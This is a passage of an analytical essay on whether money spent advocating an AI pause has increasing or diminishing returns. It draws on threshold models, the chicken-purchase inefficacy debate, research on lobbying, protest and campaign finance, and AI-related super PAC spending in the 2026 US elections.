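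More uncertainty raises the value of the next unit of effort only up to a point. For a campaign 60 units short of the best guess, the next unit adds the most when the standard deviation is 60. At a standard deviation of 120, the advocate's probability is spread so widely that the next unit adds only 0.29 percentage points to the chance of passing. For a campaign already at the best guess of 100 units, any increase in uncertainty lowers the value of the next unit.

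The confident advocate should also consider how likely her curve is to be right. If she puts that at 90%, and otherwise thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, the next unit at 40 adds 0.07 points, three times her original figure. Most of that comes from the 10% chance that she is wrong. The very low value of the first unit is the least trustworthy number in the table, because a normal distribution assigns very little probability to surprises and political forecasters are often surprised.

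Leaving aside any harm a campaign might do, all-or-nothing effort therefore makes sense only for an advocate who is confident that the threshold is far away and who either can reach it or expects that nobody will.

### Chickens, T-shirts and bills

Philosophers have long disputed the same calculation, mostly over whether one shopper can affect how many chickens farmers raise. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so each adds one chicken on average. If there is a single threshold somewhere among *n* acts, one act has a 1 in *n* chance of causing the whole effect, and its expected effect is the total divided by *n*.

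In the pause example, Kagan's reasoning applies to an advocate who thinks the threshold is equally likely to be any of the first 200 units. Each unit then adds 0.5 points, whether the campaign already has 10 units or 150.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people usually know more than that. He describes a man named Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, but a customer who knows Richard's sales record knows that her purchase has far less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing it. If sales follow a normal distribution around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, it would take more than 16 million such purchases to add one shirt on average.

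Budolfson concludes that the chance of making a difference depends mainly on the expected distance between the current position and the nearest tipping point. He thinks real supply chains contain reliable buffers that absorb the effect of one purchase, such as meat that passes its sell-by date and becomes dog food. In an election, a candidate's dependable lead absorbs the effect of one vote in the same way. The confident advocate at 40 units faces a milder version of the situation Richard's customer faces, and people who think a pause is politically hopeless face a more extreme version.

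Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept that cases like Richard's are possible and argue that the chicken market is not one of them. They start from an economic estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. Those 760,000 are the sum of the expected effects of the million purchases, so the purchases cannot all have an expected effect below 0.76. They give two reasons to think that an ordinary purchase is close to that average:

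- *Parity.* A million extra purchases in a week comes to fewer than three per supermarket. What happens in thousands of distant shops should hardly change the effect of buying a chicken in this one, so the first purchase and the millionth probably do about the same.
- *Uncertainty.* Even if production responds to sales in sudden jumps, no shopper knows total sales precisely enough to tell how close the next jump is. Averaging over everything that total sales might be smooths out the jumps.

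They also prove a lower limit for the second argument. If a shopper expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens in a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million, the effect of one purchase is at least 0.76 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.68 chickens. The 0.04 is roughly the chance that total sales fall within a particular range one million wide around the most likely total, and the 2 is a generous upper limit on how many extra chickens each purchase in a block of a million could cause.

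They answer the point about buffers with an example. Suppose shops' orders reach wholesalers only one time in ten, and wholesalers' orders reach farms only one time in ten. Each purchase then has, on average, a hundredth of its normal effect, whether it is made alone or as one of a million. If large changes in buying do reach the farms, as the market data suggest, buffers can't be stopping nearly all the small ones.

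Less of this applies to a bill than an advocate might hope. Parity fails in the pause example, where the confident advocate expects a unit at 100 to do 90 times as much as a unit at 40. A federal pause has one final vote, whereas the chicken market has many shops with many thresholds. Parity is more plausible for work that consists of many separate small decisions, such as persuading individual legislators to read a briefing. The proof doesn't help either, because when there is only one threshold, the amount it subtracts is at least as large as the average effect, so it never guarantees that a single unit does any good. Isaacs and colleagues could start from a measured response to large changes in demand, but nobody has measured how the chance of a pause responds to a large campaign.

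The uncertainty argument still applies, because advocates are unsure about both the threshold and how much everyone else on their side will spend. Suppose the confident advocate expects total spending of 40 units, with a standard deviation of 20, and this uncertainty is independent of the threshold. One more unit then adds about 0.15 points, nearly seven times the 0.02 she would get by treating total spending as fixed. She should judge her gift by the likely final total, which may be well above today's.

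Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, apply the same standard to politics. They argue that the strength of a person's reasons to join a collective effort is proportional to the expected benefits of joining. On this view, people should spend more time organising unions, lobbying, and getting out the vote in close elections, and less time arguing with hostile strangers online. They think this holds even for someone who joins out of fairness or civic virtue, because a gesture that is certain to help nobody expresses either only weakly.

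In an example from the philosopher Julia Nefsky, the thresholds are known. Three people want to buy food for two starving hikers from a vending machine that sells granola bars at $4 each and gives no change. One has $5, one has $10 and the third has only a quarter. The first two can buy three bars together, and the quarter is certain to add nothing. A donor to a pause campaign might worry that her gift will also add nothing, but she doesn't know the threshold for success.

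### Dividing a budget between causes

When every option has diminishing returns, a funder does the most good by equalising marginal returns. This means funding whatever does the most good per dollar until its returns fall to the level of the next best option, then funding both, and so on. Economists and charity evaluators often assume logarithmic returns, where each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. If a cause has importance *S* and total spending *x*, the next dollar is worth *S* ÷ *x*. This value is equal across causes when spending is proportional to importance, so a cause three times as important should get three times as much money.

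The proportions apply to everyone's spending combined. A donor with $100,000 should usually give all of it to the cause with the highest ratio of importance to spending, because her gift would hardly change the return on any cause that already receives millions.

*Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025) applies this rule to work on making advanced AI good for animals. Dickens supposed an 80% chance that AI which serves humans well would also be good for animals, leaving a 20% chance of a bad outcome. The animal work gets much less than 20% of the funding that AI safety gets. He wrote that cost-effectiveness "maybe scales with the inverse of the amount invested". If so, the next dollar does more good in the animal work. For instance, if AI safety had an importance of 1 and funding of $100 million, and the animal work had an importance of 0.2 and funding of $2 million, the next dollar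 would do ten times as much good in the animal work.

He planned to fund PauseAI US anyway. The kinds of AI safety work he liked best were also very neglected, perhaps more so than the animal work, and a pause would give both more time. His answer changed when he moved from broad fields to particular kinds of work. This is a general weakness of the inverse-spending rule, because almost any project looks neglected if its field is defined narrowly enough.

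The rule also fails at very low spending. *S* ÷ *x* becomes infinite when *x* is zero, so by this rule a campaign that nobody has started would be the best use of every dollar. *A cause can be too neglected* points out that the usual framework fails for a totally new cause and becomes confusing for newish causes with accelerating returns, where it is easier to think directly about what one can do and what would result.

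Under increasing returns, equalising marginal returns can lead a funder to divide her money in the worst way. Suppose she has 120 units to spend on two equally valuable bills that nobody else supports, and each has a threshold of about 100 units with a standard deviation of 20. If she gives each bill 60 units, their marginal returns are equal, but each has only a 2% chance of passing, so she can expect 0.05 laws. If she puts all 120 units behind one bill, it has an 84% chance of passing. With 240 units she should split the money, since each bill would get 120 and she could expect 1.7 laws.

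Taking the easiest opportunities first goes wrong for the same reason. Broi compares two projects. An ordinary project does 0.6 units of good with one unit of effort and 1 unit of good with two. A political project does no good with one unit of effort and 2 units of good with two. A donor who allocates two units of effort one at a time will put the first into the ordinary project, because it would achieve nothing in the political one. The second would add 0.4 units of good in the ordinary project and still nothing in the political one, so she puts it into the ordinary project too. She achieves 1 unit of good, when putting both units of effort into the political project would have achieved 2.

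Increasing returns can also turn a small error in a funder's estimate into a large error in funding. If returns are diminishing, a funder who slightly overrates a campaign will give it slightly too much, but if there is a threshold, a small change in her estimate may move the right amount from nothing to the full cost of the campaign. Dickens is partly making this kind of bet, since he expects most of the value of protests to come from a small chance that they grow a lot, through natural momentum or after some event that alarms many people. That is a reason to fund a small movement, but it relies on the steep part of the curve, where the inverse-spending rule is least reliable.

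### When a policy needs two things at once

The threshold model treats effort as a single quantity. But someone who wants a complete strategy first thinks that a pause needs both political will and a way to enforce it. If *w* is the chance that governments become willing and *m* is the chance that the machinery for enforcement is ready, and the two are independent, the chance of a working pause is:

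*p* = *w* × *m*

Suppose *w* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.2, so the chance of a pause, *p* = *wm*, is 0.02. Raising *w* by 0.01 adds 0.002 to *p*, while raising *m* by 0.01 adds 0.001. If both factors cost the same to raise, effort does the most good raising the lower one, because each gain is multiplied by the other factor. But if $100,000 would raise *m* three times as much as it would raise *w*, the donor would do more good by funding inspection technology, even though political will is scarcer.

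When *m* is zero, raising *w* adds nothing. Budolfson and Spears describe a similar problem in ordinary charity. The good a donation does is the product of three factors: how much good the charity's activity does, how much the activity grows with the budget, and how much the budget grows with the donation. Any of these can be a "hidden zero". The last is easy to miss. It could be zero if, for example, a large funder tops up a group to a fixed budget every year. A donation to that group would save the large funder money and leave the group's budget unchanged.

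Those who want a complete strategy first are right if *m* is close to zero and stays there whatever campaigners do. Neither condition seems to hold for a global pause in late 2026. MIRI and the AI Futures Project have written detailed plans, and people are building tools to monitor data centres. Political will can also create machinery, since governments tend to hire inspectors after they decide to inspect something. Suppose *w* is 0.1 and *m* is 0, but each increase of 0.01 in *w* also raises *m* by 0.005. The first increase then raises *p* from zero to 0.00055. That is about a quarter of what the same increase achieves when *m* is already 0.2, so preparation makes campaigning more effective but isn't required for it.

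### Adding a chance of harm

A campaign can also cause a backlash. If a unit of effort adds *h* to the chance of a backlash that would do harm *H*, the unit's value is *V* × *f*(*e*) − *H* × *h*. Suppose a backlash would do half as much harm as a pause would do good. For the confident advocate at 40 units, the next unit is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.04 points to the chance of a backlash. At 80 units, she could accept up to 2.4 points. A small risk of backlash can therefore rule out the early units of a campaign, when each does little good, but it matters much less near the threshold.

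Karnofsky and Leicht worry instead that the campaign will win the wrong law. A backlash would come from the campaigning itself, but this harm occurs only if the policy passes, so it changes *V*. Suppose a fraction *q* of the laws that might pass would do as much harm as a good law does good. The value of passing is then (1 − 2*q*) × *V*. If *q* is 0.3, every unit is worth 40% of what it would be if *q* were zero. If *q* is above one half, every unit does harm, and the units that most increase the chance of passage do the most. An advocate who thinks *q* is near one half should work on the wording of the law before adding to the pressure for it.

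### What a pause would be worth

One way to estimate the remaining term, *V*, is to value a day's delay at the price donors already pay to save lives. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, estimates that another $300 million in donations would save about 30,000 lives. That is $10,000 a life, or very roughly 50 cents per extra day of life. If there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone, delaying it by a day gives 8 billion people a 10% chance of one more day. That is an expected 800 million days of life, worth about $400 million.

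That sum leaves out two effects that may be larger. About 164,000 people die each day, and a safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. A delay may also make AI safer when it arrives. The table assumes that the people who die would otherwise have lived another 20 years, that the average person alive has 40 years left, and that a year of delay cuts extinction risk by one percentage point.

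| Effect of one day's delay | Expected days of life |
|---|---|
| Everyone lives a day longer if AI is going to kill them (10% chance) | +0.8 billion |
| People die whom safe AI would have saved (90% chance) | −1.1 billion |
| The risk of extinction falls by 1/365 of a percentage point | +3.2 billion |
| Total | +2.9 billion |

Without the third row, the total is slightly negative, so the case for delay depends on whether people use the time to make AI safer. Carlsmith's estimate of how long a pause remains worthwhile also implied this. Someone who counts future generations would give the third row far more weight, because extinction would also prevent those generations from existing.

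At 50 cents a day, 2.9 billion days are worth about $1.5 billion, and a one-year pause would be worth over $500 billion. Even the confident advocate's first unit, which adds 0.02 points, would then return more than $100 million for $100,000. These figures should not impress anyone very much, because 50 cents is the best charities' cost of saving a day of life rather than the value of that day, and people in rich countries pay far more to live longer. Nearly everything else that might prevent the same catastrophe, including alignment research, also looks like a bargain by this method. A donor might choose AI over malaria because *V* is enormous, but she would need other grounds for choosing among AI projects.

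Differences in *V* between policies do matter for that choice. In the forecast by Gould and Bostock, a 60-day waiting period delays superintelligence by 126 days. Plan A aims for ten years, about 29 times as long. If value were proportional to delay, a unit put into the waiting period would have to raise its chance of passing 29 times as much as a unit put into Plan A to do the same good. Suppose both policies had the confident advocate's curve, with the campaign for Plan A at 40 units and the one for the waiting period at 80. The next unit would then raise the waiting period's chance of passing 55 times as much as it would raise Plan A's, so it would do nearly twice as much good if put into the waiting period, the weaker policy. That advantage would be larger if, as Carlsmith thinks, the first years of delay are the most valuable.

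## How lobbying, protest and campaign money scale

The donor's $100,000 would go to a campaign that already exists, so she needs to know what additional advocacy would achieve. Most research tests only whether advocacy has any effect. Suppose a study compares towns that had a campaign with towns that had none, and finds that the campaign won 1,000 votes per town. A second campaign in the same towns might win another 1,000 votes per town, or 200, or 3,000. To tell whether returns rise or fall, researchers have to compare at least three levels of effort, such as no campaign, one campaign and two campaigns, and few studies of politics do this.

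### Lobbying

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington and followed them for four years, starting in 1999. The random sample matters because the fights that make the news are unusual. They interviewed more than 300 people and published the results in 2009 as *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They found only a weak link between a side's resources and whether it got what it wanted. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues over the four years, but where it did change, it usually changed a lot.

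Money may still help despite its weak link to policy outcomes. Existing policy already reflects what powerful groups won in the past, so many of them spend money only to keep it. Rich and poor groups also often end up on the same side. A company may spend $10 million on a fight it expects to lose and $1 million on one it expects to win, which makes spending look harmful. Baumgartner and colleagues compared richer sides with poorer ones, rather than the same side with different amounts of money.

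The finding that policy stays still for years and then changes a lot fits the idea of a threshold, and it fits equally well with the idea that elections and accidents change policy while lobbyists wait. In either case, an evaluator who checked on a typical campaign after two years would probably see no result.

*Policy Influence and Private Returns to Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Karam Kang, 2016) comes closer to the donor's question. Kang collected data on federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying on it, then fitted a game-theoretic model in which companies choose how much to spend to change a policy's chance of passing. Spending had a very small effect on that chance, but the average return was over 130% because the policies were worth so much to the companies. For example, if a bill is worth $1 billion to a company, $1 million of lobbying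 earns a 130% return by raising the bill's chance of passing by 0.23 percentage points.

Real lobbyists can therefore profit from very small changes in probability. But Kang's estimate covers one industry in one Congress, and depends on the model's assumptions about how spending affects probability. We also can't infer the return on the next dollar from an average return. Energy companies mostly wanted changes that helped their business, whereas a pause would stop the main activity of some of the richest companies in the world.

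Lerner (2020), in *Informational Lobbying*, reviewed the research on lobbyists who try to influence Congress by talking to legislators and their staff. He left out campaign contributions and grassroots pressure. He found the evidence considerably worse than in other areas of social science, and attached a confidence level to each conclusion:

- Lobbying can change policy (85%).
- Well-funded groups are in general no more likely to succeed than poorer opponents (80%).
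- A dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for it (70%).
- Lobbying works better when the public, or the legislator's own voters, are not paying attention (65%).
- The side that lobbies more on an issue is slightly more likely to win (60%).

The second and last conclusions are compatible, because a rich group may spend very little on a particular bill. The last comes closest to a claim about scale, but Lerner trusted it least.

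His other conclusions are discouraging for anyone who lobbies for a pause today. A pause would change existing policy, so a dollar spent lobbying for it does less than a dollar spent against it. AI also gets far more public attention than it did in 2020, so private meetings may matter less now. But that attention could make protests and letters from voters matter more.

Lerner also describes the economist Gordon Tullock's puzzle about campaign contributions: why is there so little money in politics? In 2019 the American market for new vehicles was worth nearly half a trillion dollars, and the car industry spent $70 million on lobbying, about 0.01% of that. If another dollar of lobbying reliably earned $2.30, we would expect companies to spend far more. Returns may fall quickly after the first few million dollars, companies may not know how good the returns are, or much of the benefit may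 go to competitors who did not pay. The puzzle is suggestive, but it does not show which of these explanations is correct.

Theories of lobbying differ on how its effects scale with spending. Hall and Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, arguments and contacts that an overworked office could not produce. If so, the first $100,000 spent helping a willing sponsor of a pause bill could do a lot, but returns would fall once the sponsor's staff had all the help they could use. Austen-Smith and Wright thought that groups lobby their friends to stop the other side from winning them over. If so, part of each new dollar only cancels an opponent's dollar, and the value of the new dollar depends on whether the opponent responds.

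### Protest

On April 15, 2009, the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed taxes and government spending, held rallies across the US. Rain kept people at home in some counties. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and three colleagues estimated the effect of additional protesters by comparing rainy counties with dry ones that had been about equally likely to get rain that day.

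Places with good weather had larger rallies, and later had stronger local Tea Party groups and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Members of Congress from those places also voted more conservatively. Madestam and colleagues estimated that each additional protester added seven to fourteen Republican votes.

This study varies the amount of protest, so it bears more directly on the donor's choice than a comparison of places with and without rallies. But it gives only one average figure, so it doesn't show whether returns rise or fall, such as whether the thousandth protester in a town added more votes than the hundredth.

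The method also assumes that rain affects votes only through the size of the rally. The estimate is the difference in votes between dry and rainy counties divided by the difference in protesters. If dry counties had 100 more protesters and 1,000 more Republican votes, the estimate would be ten votes per protester. But if the dry weather had won 300 of those votes in some other way, the true figure would be seven. *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, by Jonathan Mellon, lists nearly 200 other variables that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might be such a route. Most are implausible for a single wet day in April, but even a small effect on votes through one of them would matter, because few people attend rallies compared with the number who vote.

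Neighbouring counties also tend to get the same weather. A storm over fifty counties is closer to one observation than to fifty, so a study that treats them as separate can look far more precise than it is. A common check is to test whether rain on days without rallies also predicts the later votes. If it often does, the rallies' apparent effect is probably a coincidence of geography.

In his 2025 review of protest research, Dickens gave the most weight to natural experiments of this kind. Several of them use rain and could share a flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies with unrelated methods. His conclusion that peaceful protests probably help still seems right, since it would be odd for every error to bias the results in the same direction.

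The Tea Party estimate of seven to fourteen votes per protester can't safely be applied to the 300 people on the London march in February 2026, which would give a total of 2,100 to 4,200 votes. The Tea Party rallies took place in hundreds of towns on one day, with national television coverage, and fed a movement that already had money and a party to join. Three hundred people may each have much less effect than they would in a crowd of half a million. If so, returns to protest increase over that range, but no study has measured this.

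The effect of more protest also depends on whether it is violent. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the US between 1960 and 1972. Democratic presidential candidates' vote share was 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher in counties near nonviolent protests. Wasow also used rainfall to estimate that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. A movement that became violent as it grew could therefore lose support.

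### Campaign money

Elections offer better data than lobbying or protest, because candidates report their spending and officials count the votes. But simply comparing spending with votes is misleading. Incumbents in trouble raise and spend more, so high spending often accompanies a poor result. Challengers attract money when they already look likely to win, which makes their spending seem more effective than it is.

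Steven Levitt tried to avoid both errors in 1994 by studying congressional races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. If one of them spent more the second time, a fixed difference in talent or in the district could not explain the change in the vote. Levitt found that spending had an extremely small effect, whoever spent the money. Some later researchers found larger effects using other methods. A candidate's appeal can also change between elections, along with their spending.

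Experiments solve this problem for particular tactics. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines 49 field experiments. Its best estimate is that canvassing, mail and advertising have no effect, on average, on which candidate people choose in a general election. Campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. They could also persuade voters by contacting them long before election day, but that effect faded. Sometimes they succeeded by first identifying which voters were open to persuasion.

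One experiment did vary the amount of advertising. In early 2006, Alan Gerber and three colleagues worked with the Texas governor's re-election campaign, which spent about $2 million on television and radio advertising under their design. They randomly chose when the television advertisements began in each area and how many ran, and polled about 1,000 registered voters a day. The advertisements had a strong effect, but it soon disappeared. Timing may therefore matter more than volume, and doubling the advertisements in March would do little to affect a vote in November.

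Donors can also pay to get existing supporters to vote, which is easier than changing minds. Shulman (2019), in *Some personal thoughts on EA and systemic change*, interprets the turnout experiments as showing that each additional vote costs a few hundred dollars. He also cites an estimate by the statistician Andrew Gelman that a vote in a swing state has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. At $300 a vote, the donor's $100,000 would buy about 333 votes and a 1 in 30,000 chance of deciding the election.

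At that scale the returns are almost perfectly flat. Nobody can forecast a close state to within 333 votes, so the second 333 votes are worth about as much as the first. Shulman makes the much stronger claim that returns stay fairly flat over a large range. He argues that the wider political culture sets the price of a vote and that campaigns could absorb billions of dollars at about the current price.

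If Shulman is right, a funder should put either very little money or an enormous amount into broad political spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that politics does one unit of good per $1 million at any scale, while specialised AI safety work starts at ten units and falls to one after $500 million has been spent. A funder with $400 million would spend it all on safety work, while one with $2 billion would spend $500 million on safety work and the remaining $1.5 billion on politics. Shulman makes an exception for unusually close elections, which are a reason to save money until one comes.

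The claim is plausible for established parties, which have already spent billions finding the cheapest votes, but less so for a pause, on which campaigners spend a few million dollars a year. Shulman himself treated focused work on a small field as different from general political spending. When he wrote, AI safety had a budget of tens of millions of dollars, and he thought direct work mattered more to it than the typical difference between two candidates. He also expected think tanks, lobbying and grassroots organising to beat campaign spending in some cases, and thought ballot initiatives might beat spending on candidates. Even a yes-or-no vote can lead to partial success, as when an initiative he praised, to increase foreign aid from Zurich, ended in a compromise proposal that doubled the aid.

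### Do these studies show diminishing returns?

Many people who compare charities believe that political spending has diminishing returns, and they sometimes cite this research as evidence. In one online debate, a participant listed the literature on lobbying and campaign finance among several reasons to expect diminishing returns, but another read the linked articles and could not find the result. According to the first article, lobbying works better on issues that get little public attention. According to the second, money seems to matter in primaries and local elections but not in general elections. These findings compare different issues or races, rather than the first and second dollar spent on the same one.

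The critic was right that a low average effect is different from a declining effect, and that most of these studies can't distinguish the two. But this is not evidence for increasing returns either.

The other arguments in that debate did not depend on political data. One was that returns diminish because funders take the easiest opportunities first. This assumes that they can fund each opportunity separately, but a pause campaign may need several at once. Another was that returns must fall eventually because a risk cannot fall below zero, just as a bill's chance of passing cannot exceed 100%. That is true, but it does not show that returns are already falling for a campaign whose chance of success is still close to zero.

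The two participants also disagreed about returns to research, which depend on the unit of measurement. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so returns measured in doublings have fallen steeply. But each doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors, so the number added per researcher has risen more than 50,000-fold. Returns in politics also depend on the unit. As a campaign approaches a majority, it might win votes at a constant price and get less news coverage from each rally, but gain more probability of victory with each dollar.

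A movement can grow without having increasing returns, though people often take growth as a sign of them. If every ten members recruit one more, a donor who pays to recruit ten members gets eleven, but the return per dollar is the same at any size. Returns increase only if recruiting gets cheaper as the movement grows, perhaps because people have heard of it or their friends have joined. PauseAI's training of organisers clearly has a multiplier, but whether it has increasing returns depends on whether the fiftieth local group costs less to start than the fifth.

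Public health advocates sometimes plan explicitly around small probabilities. One group of charity analysts estimated that a campaign to get a government to reduce the salt in food has a 6% chance of succeeding in a single country over three years. At that rate, 16 such campaigns would produce about one success on average, but there would be a 37% chance that all 16 failed.

A funder can scale up in two ways. She can repeat the campaign in more countries, each with its own 6% chance of success, so returns stay roughly constant until she runs out of promising countries. Or she can spend more in one country, by hiring professional lobbyists instead of a small charity, or former officials instead of ordinary lobbyists. The analysts thought this would raise the chance of success, with diminishing returns. The 6% is a judgement, not a measured rate, and they gave no matching figure for the more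 expensive team. Supporters of national pause laws can repeat a campaign country by country, but supporters of a global pause have to win a single agreement that includes the US and China.

### Shocks that change public opinion

Some large policy changes follow a sudden event more closely than they follow any rise in campaign spending. Moyer, whose four roles PauseAI borrowed, used the term "trigger events" for shocking, well-publicised incidents that vividly show the public a problem.

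In the 1990s, opposition to genetically modified food rose in nearly every EU country. It followed shocks that had little to do with genetic modification: people had caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, a French university had a scandal over asbestos, and farmers in Belgium had used chicken feed contaminated with dioxin. Each made governments look unable to manage biological and environmental risks. From the late 1990s until 2004, the EU approved no new genetically modified crops. This de facto moratorium ended after the EU wrote rules on labelling and tracing.

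Germany's reaction to the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011 was faster. Arlt and Wolling found that opposition to nuclear power in Germany rose from 31% to 73% within about a year. The government had extended the lives of the country's reactors only months before the accident. It reversed that decision, and the last reactors closed in 2023. Nuclear power had supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity, and estimates of the cost of giving it up range from €18 billion to €250 billion.

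Supporters of a pause may find both cases encouraging because the public turned against a large industry quickly and at high cost. PauseAI would add that Germany had an anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s. People who want a complete strategy first could point out that the accident revived a plan German officials had already worked out, which an earlier government had passed into law in 2002.

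Neither case shows what a larger movement would have added. France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accident, which might reflect weaker movements. But Germany also had a strong Green party, an important state election two weeks after the accident and bitter memories of fallout from Chernobyl. People also picked both examples because they were successes. A fair test would include accidents after which nothing changed, which are harder to remember.

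If a movement's success depends mostly on a shock, money spent on the movement beforehand appears to have no return for years and then, perhaps, a very high one. In 2026 the AI industry had several incidents that might count as such shocks, followed by a national election.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the industry-backed committee that began with more than $100 million and planned to spend $125 million, is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It did well at first. In March it spent $500,000 or more backing each of three candidates in Republican primaries, and all three won, as Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported.

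By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million, according to Hashim and Irwin. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because the company's staff revolted. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had meanwhile spent $48 million on candidates who favoured regulation. They were spending more than their opponents, although they had expected to be outspent.

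The largest fight was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, sought the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a network that gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Although Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

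In November the Democrats won a landslide. The table gives the main groups' results. It includes Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, because its strategy was a model for the AI industry's. Gage gives the AI groups' results.

| Group | What it wanted | Money | General-election result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A light national law that overrides state laws | $28.4 million spent by mid-October | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
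| Public First | Binding rules for frontier AI companies | About $15 million on the Bores primary alone | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | To make AI-industry money a political liability | $11.7 million raised by mid-October | All five politicians it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | To defeat opponents of AI and data-centre rules | $4 million announced in October | All six politicians it opposed lost |
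| Fairshake | Friendly rules for cryptocurrency | $154.5 million spent | Lost three of four competitive races |

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in the general election. Press reports put the amount at $4.8 million, though Gage found only $3.2 million in the official records. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". One of the March winners, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost in November. Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

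The midterm results may not show that safety money works and industry money doesn't. Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might," but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argued that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, pointed out that more people said the same of other issues, including corruption and the cost of living.

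### Why one election cannot show the returns

Measuring the return on political money requires knowing what would have happened without it, which a win rate doesn't show. A spokesman for Fairshake told an industry newsletter that the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Molly White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of 18 competitive races.

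A group whose money had no effect could have had almost the same record. If it backed 74 candidates with a 98% chance of winning and 18 with a 50% chance, it would expect to win about 82 of the 92 races, or 89%. A donor can therefore learn almost nothing from the win rate about whether the money changed votes. Super PACs have reasons to back safe candidates, since a gift may buy loyalty and a high win rate frightens other politicians. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, according to Stan.

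Looking only at competitive races removes that problem but leaves too few cases. If a standard contribution raised a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, which would be an excellent result, a researcher would need about 780 such races for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. By the morning after the election, the Associated Press and others had called twelve of the competitive races with crypto or AI money, and the side with that money had lost nine (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Vote margins contain more information than wins and losses, but they don't solve the next problem.

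The Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in these elections, so nearly anyone who opposed Republicans did well. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claimed eleven defeats between them, but both had opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so the total covers ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a California Democrat. His defeat is slightly better evidence because the national mood cannot easily explain it.

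Public First supported candidates from both parties in the same year and on the same issue, and its results show how much party mattered. Gage lists four Democrats it backed, all of whom won, and five Republicans, of whom only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Looking at only one party's races would therefore make the money seem more or less effective than it does across the full list.

Sherrod Brown's two races in Ohio also cannot show what campaign money did in either year, because his opponent and the national mood changed between them. Crypto groups spent about $40 million against him in 2024, and Fairshake took credit when he lost his Senate seat. In 2026 they spent $64 million to stop him from returning, and he won.

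Spending by one side also causes its opponents to spend. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates open to AI regulation after he saw what Leading the Future was doing. If $1 million from one side prompts $1 million from the other, the net effect may be close to zero even if each dollar helps the side that spends it. An estimate of the return on Leading the Future's first $100 million should therefore include the effect of the safety money it provoked, which may well have hurt its cause. Safety groups face the same risk now that they are the larger spenders.

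Even the amount spent is uncertain. Stan gives a total of $79 million for AI super PACs, while Gage gives $72.3 million from a different tracker. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. If some of that money paid for campaigning that the trackers miss, the group's cost per race was higher than it appears.

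All this concerns the average effect of the money. To learn how the effect changes with scale, a researcher would also have to compare similar races that got different amounts for reasons unrelated to their prospects, but political committees send more money where they think it will matter. Two possible effects beyond the election result are even harder to measure, and either could matter more than winning a seat. Bores said the spending on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry money less after its defeats.

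PauseAI US could get better evidence about its own work by choosing 90 similar congressional districts and randomly assigning 30 to get no organiser, 30 a part-time one and 30 a full-time one. After six months it could count its meetings with congressional staff and the members of Congress who had endorsed a pause. If one organiser costs $100,000 a year, the trial would cost about $2.25 million, several times what PauseAI has spent since 2023. A cheaper version could vary the number of letters or phone calls from volunteers. Either version would show whether a second unit of effort wins as many endorsements as the first, but not how many endorsements it takes to get a pause.

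## Whether a loud demand for a pause helps or harms other safety policies

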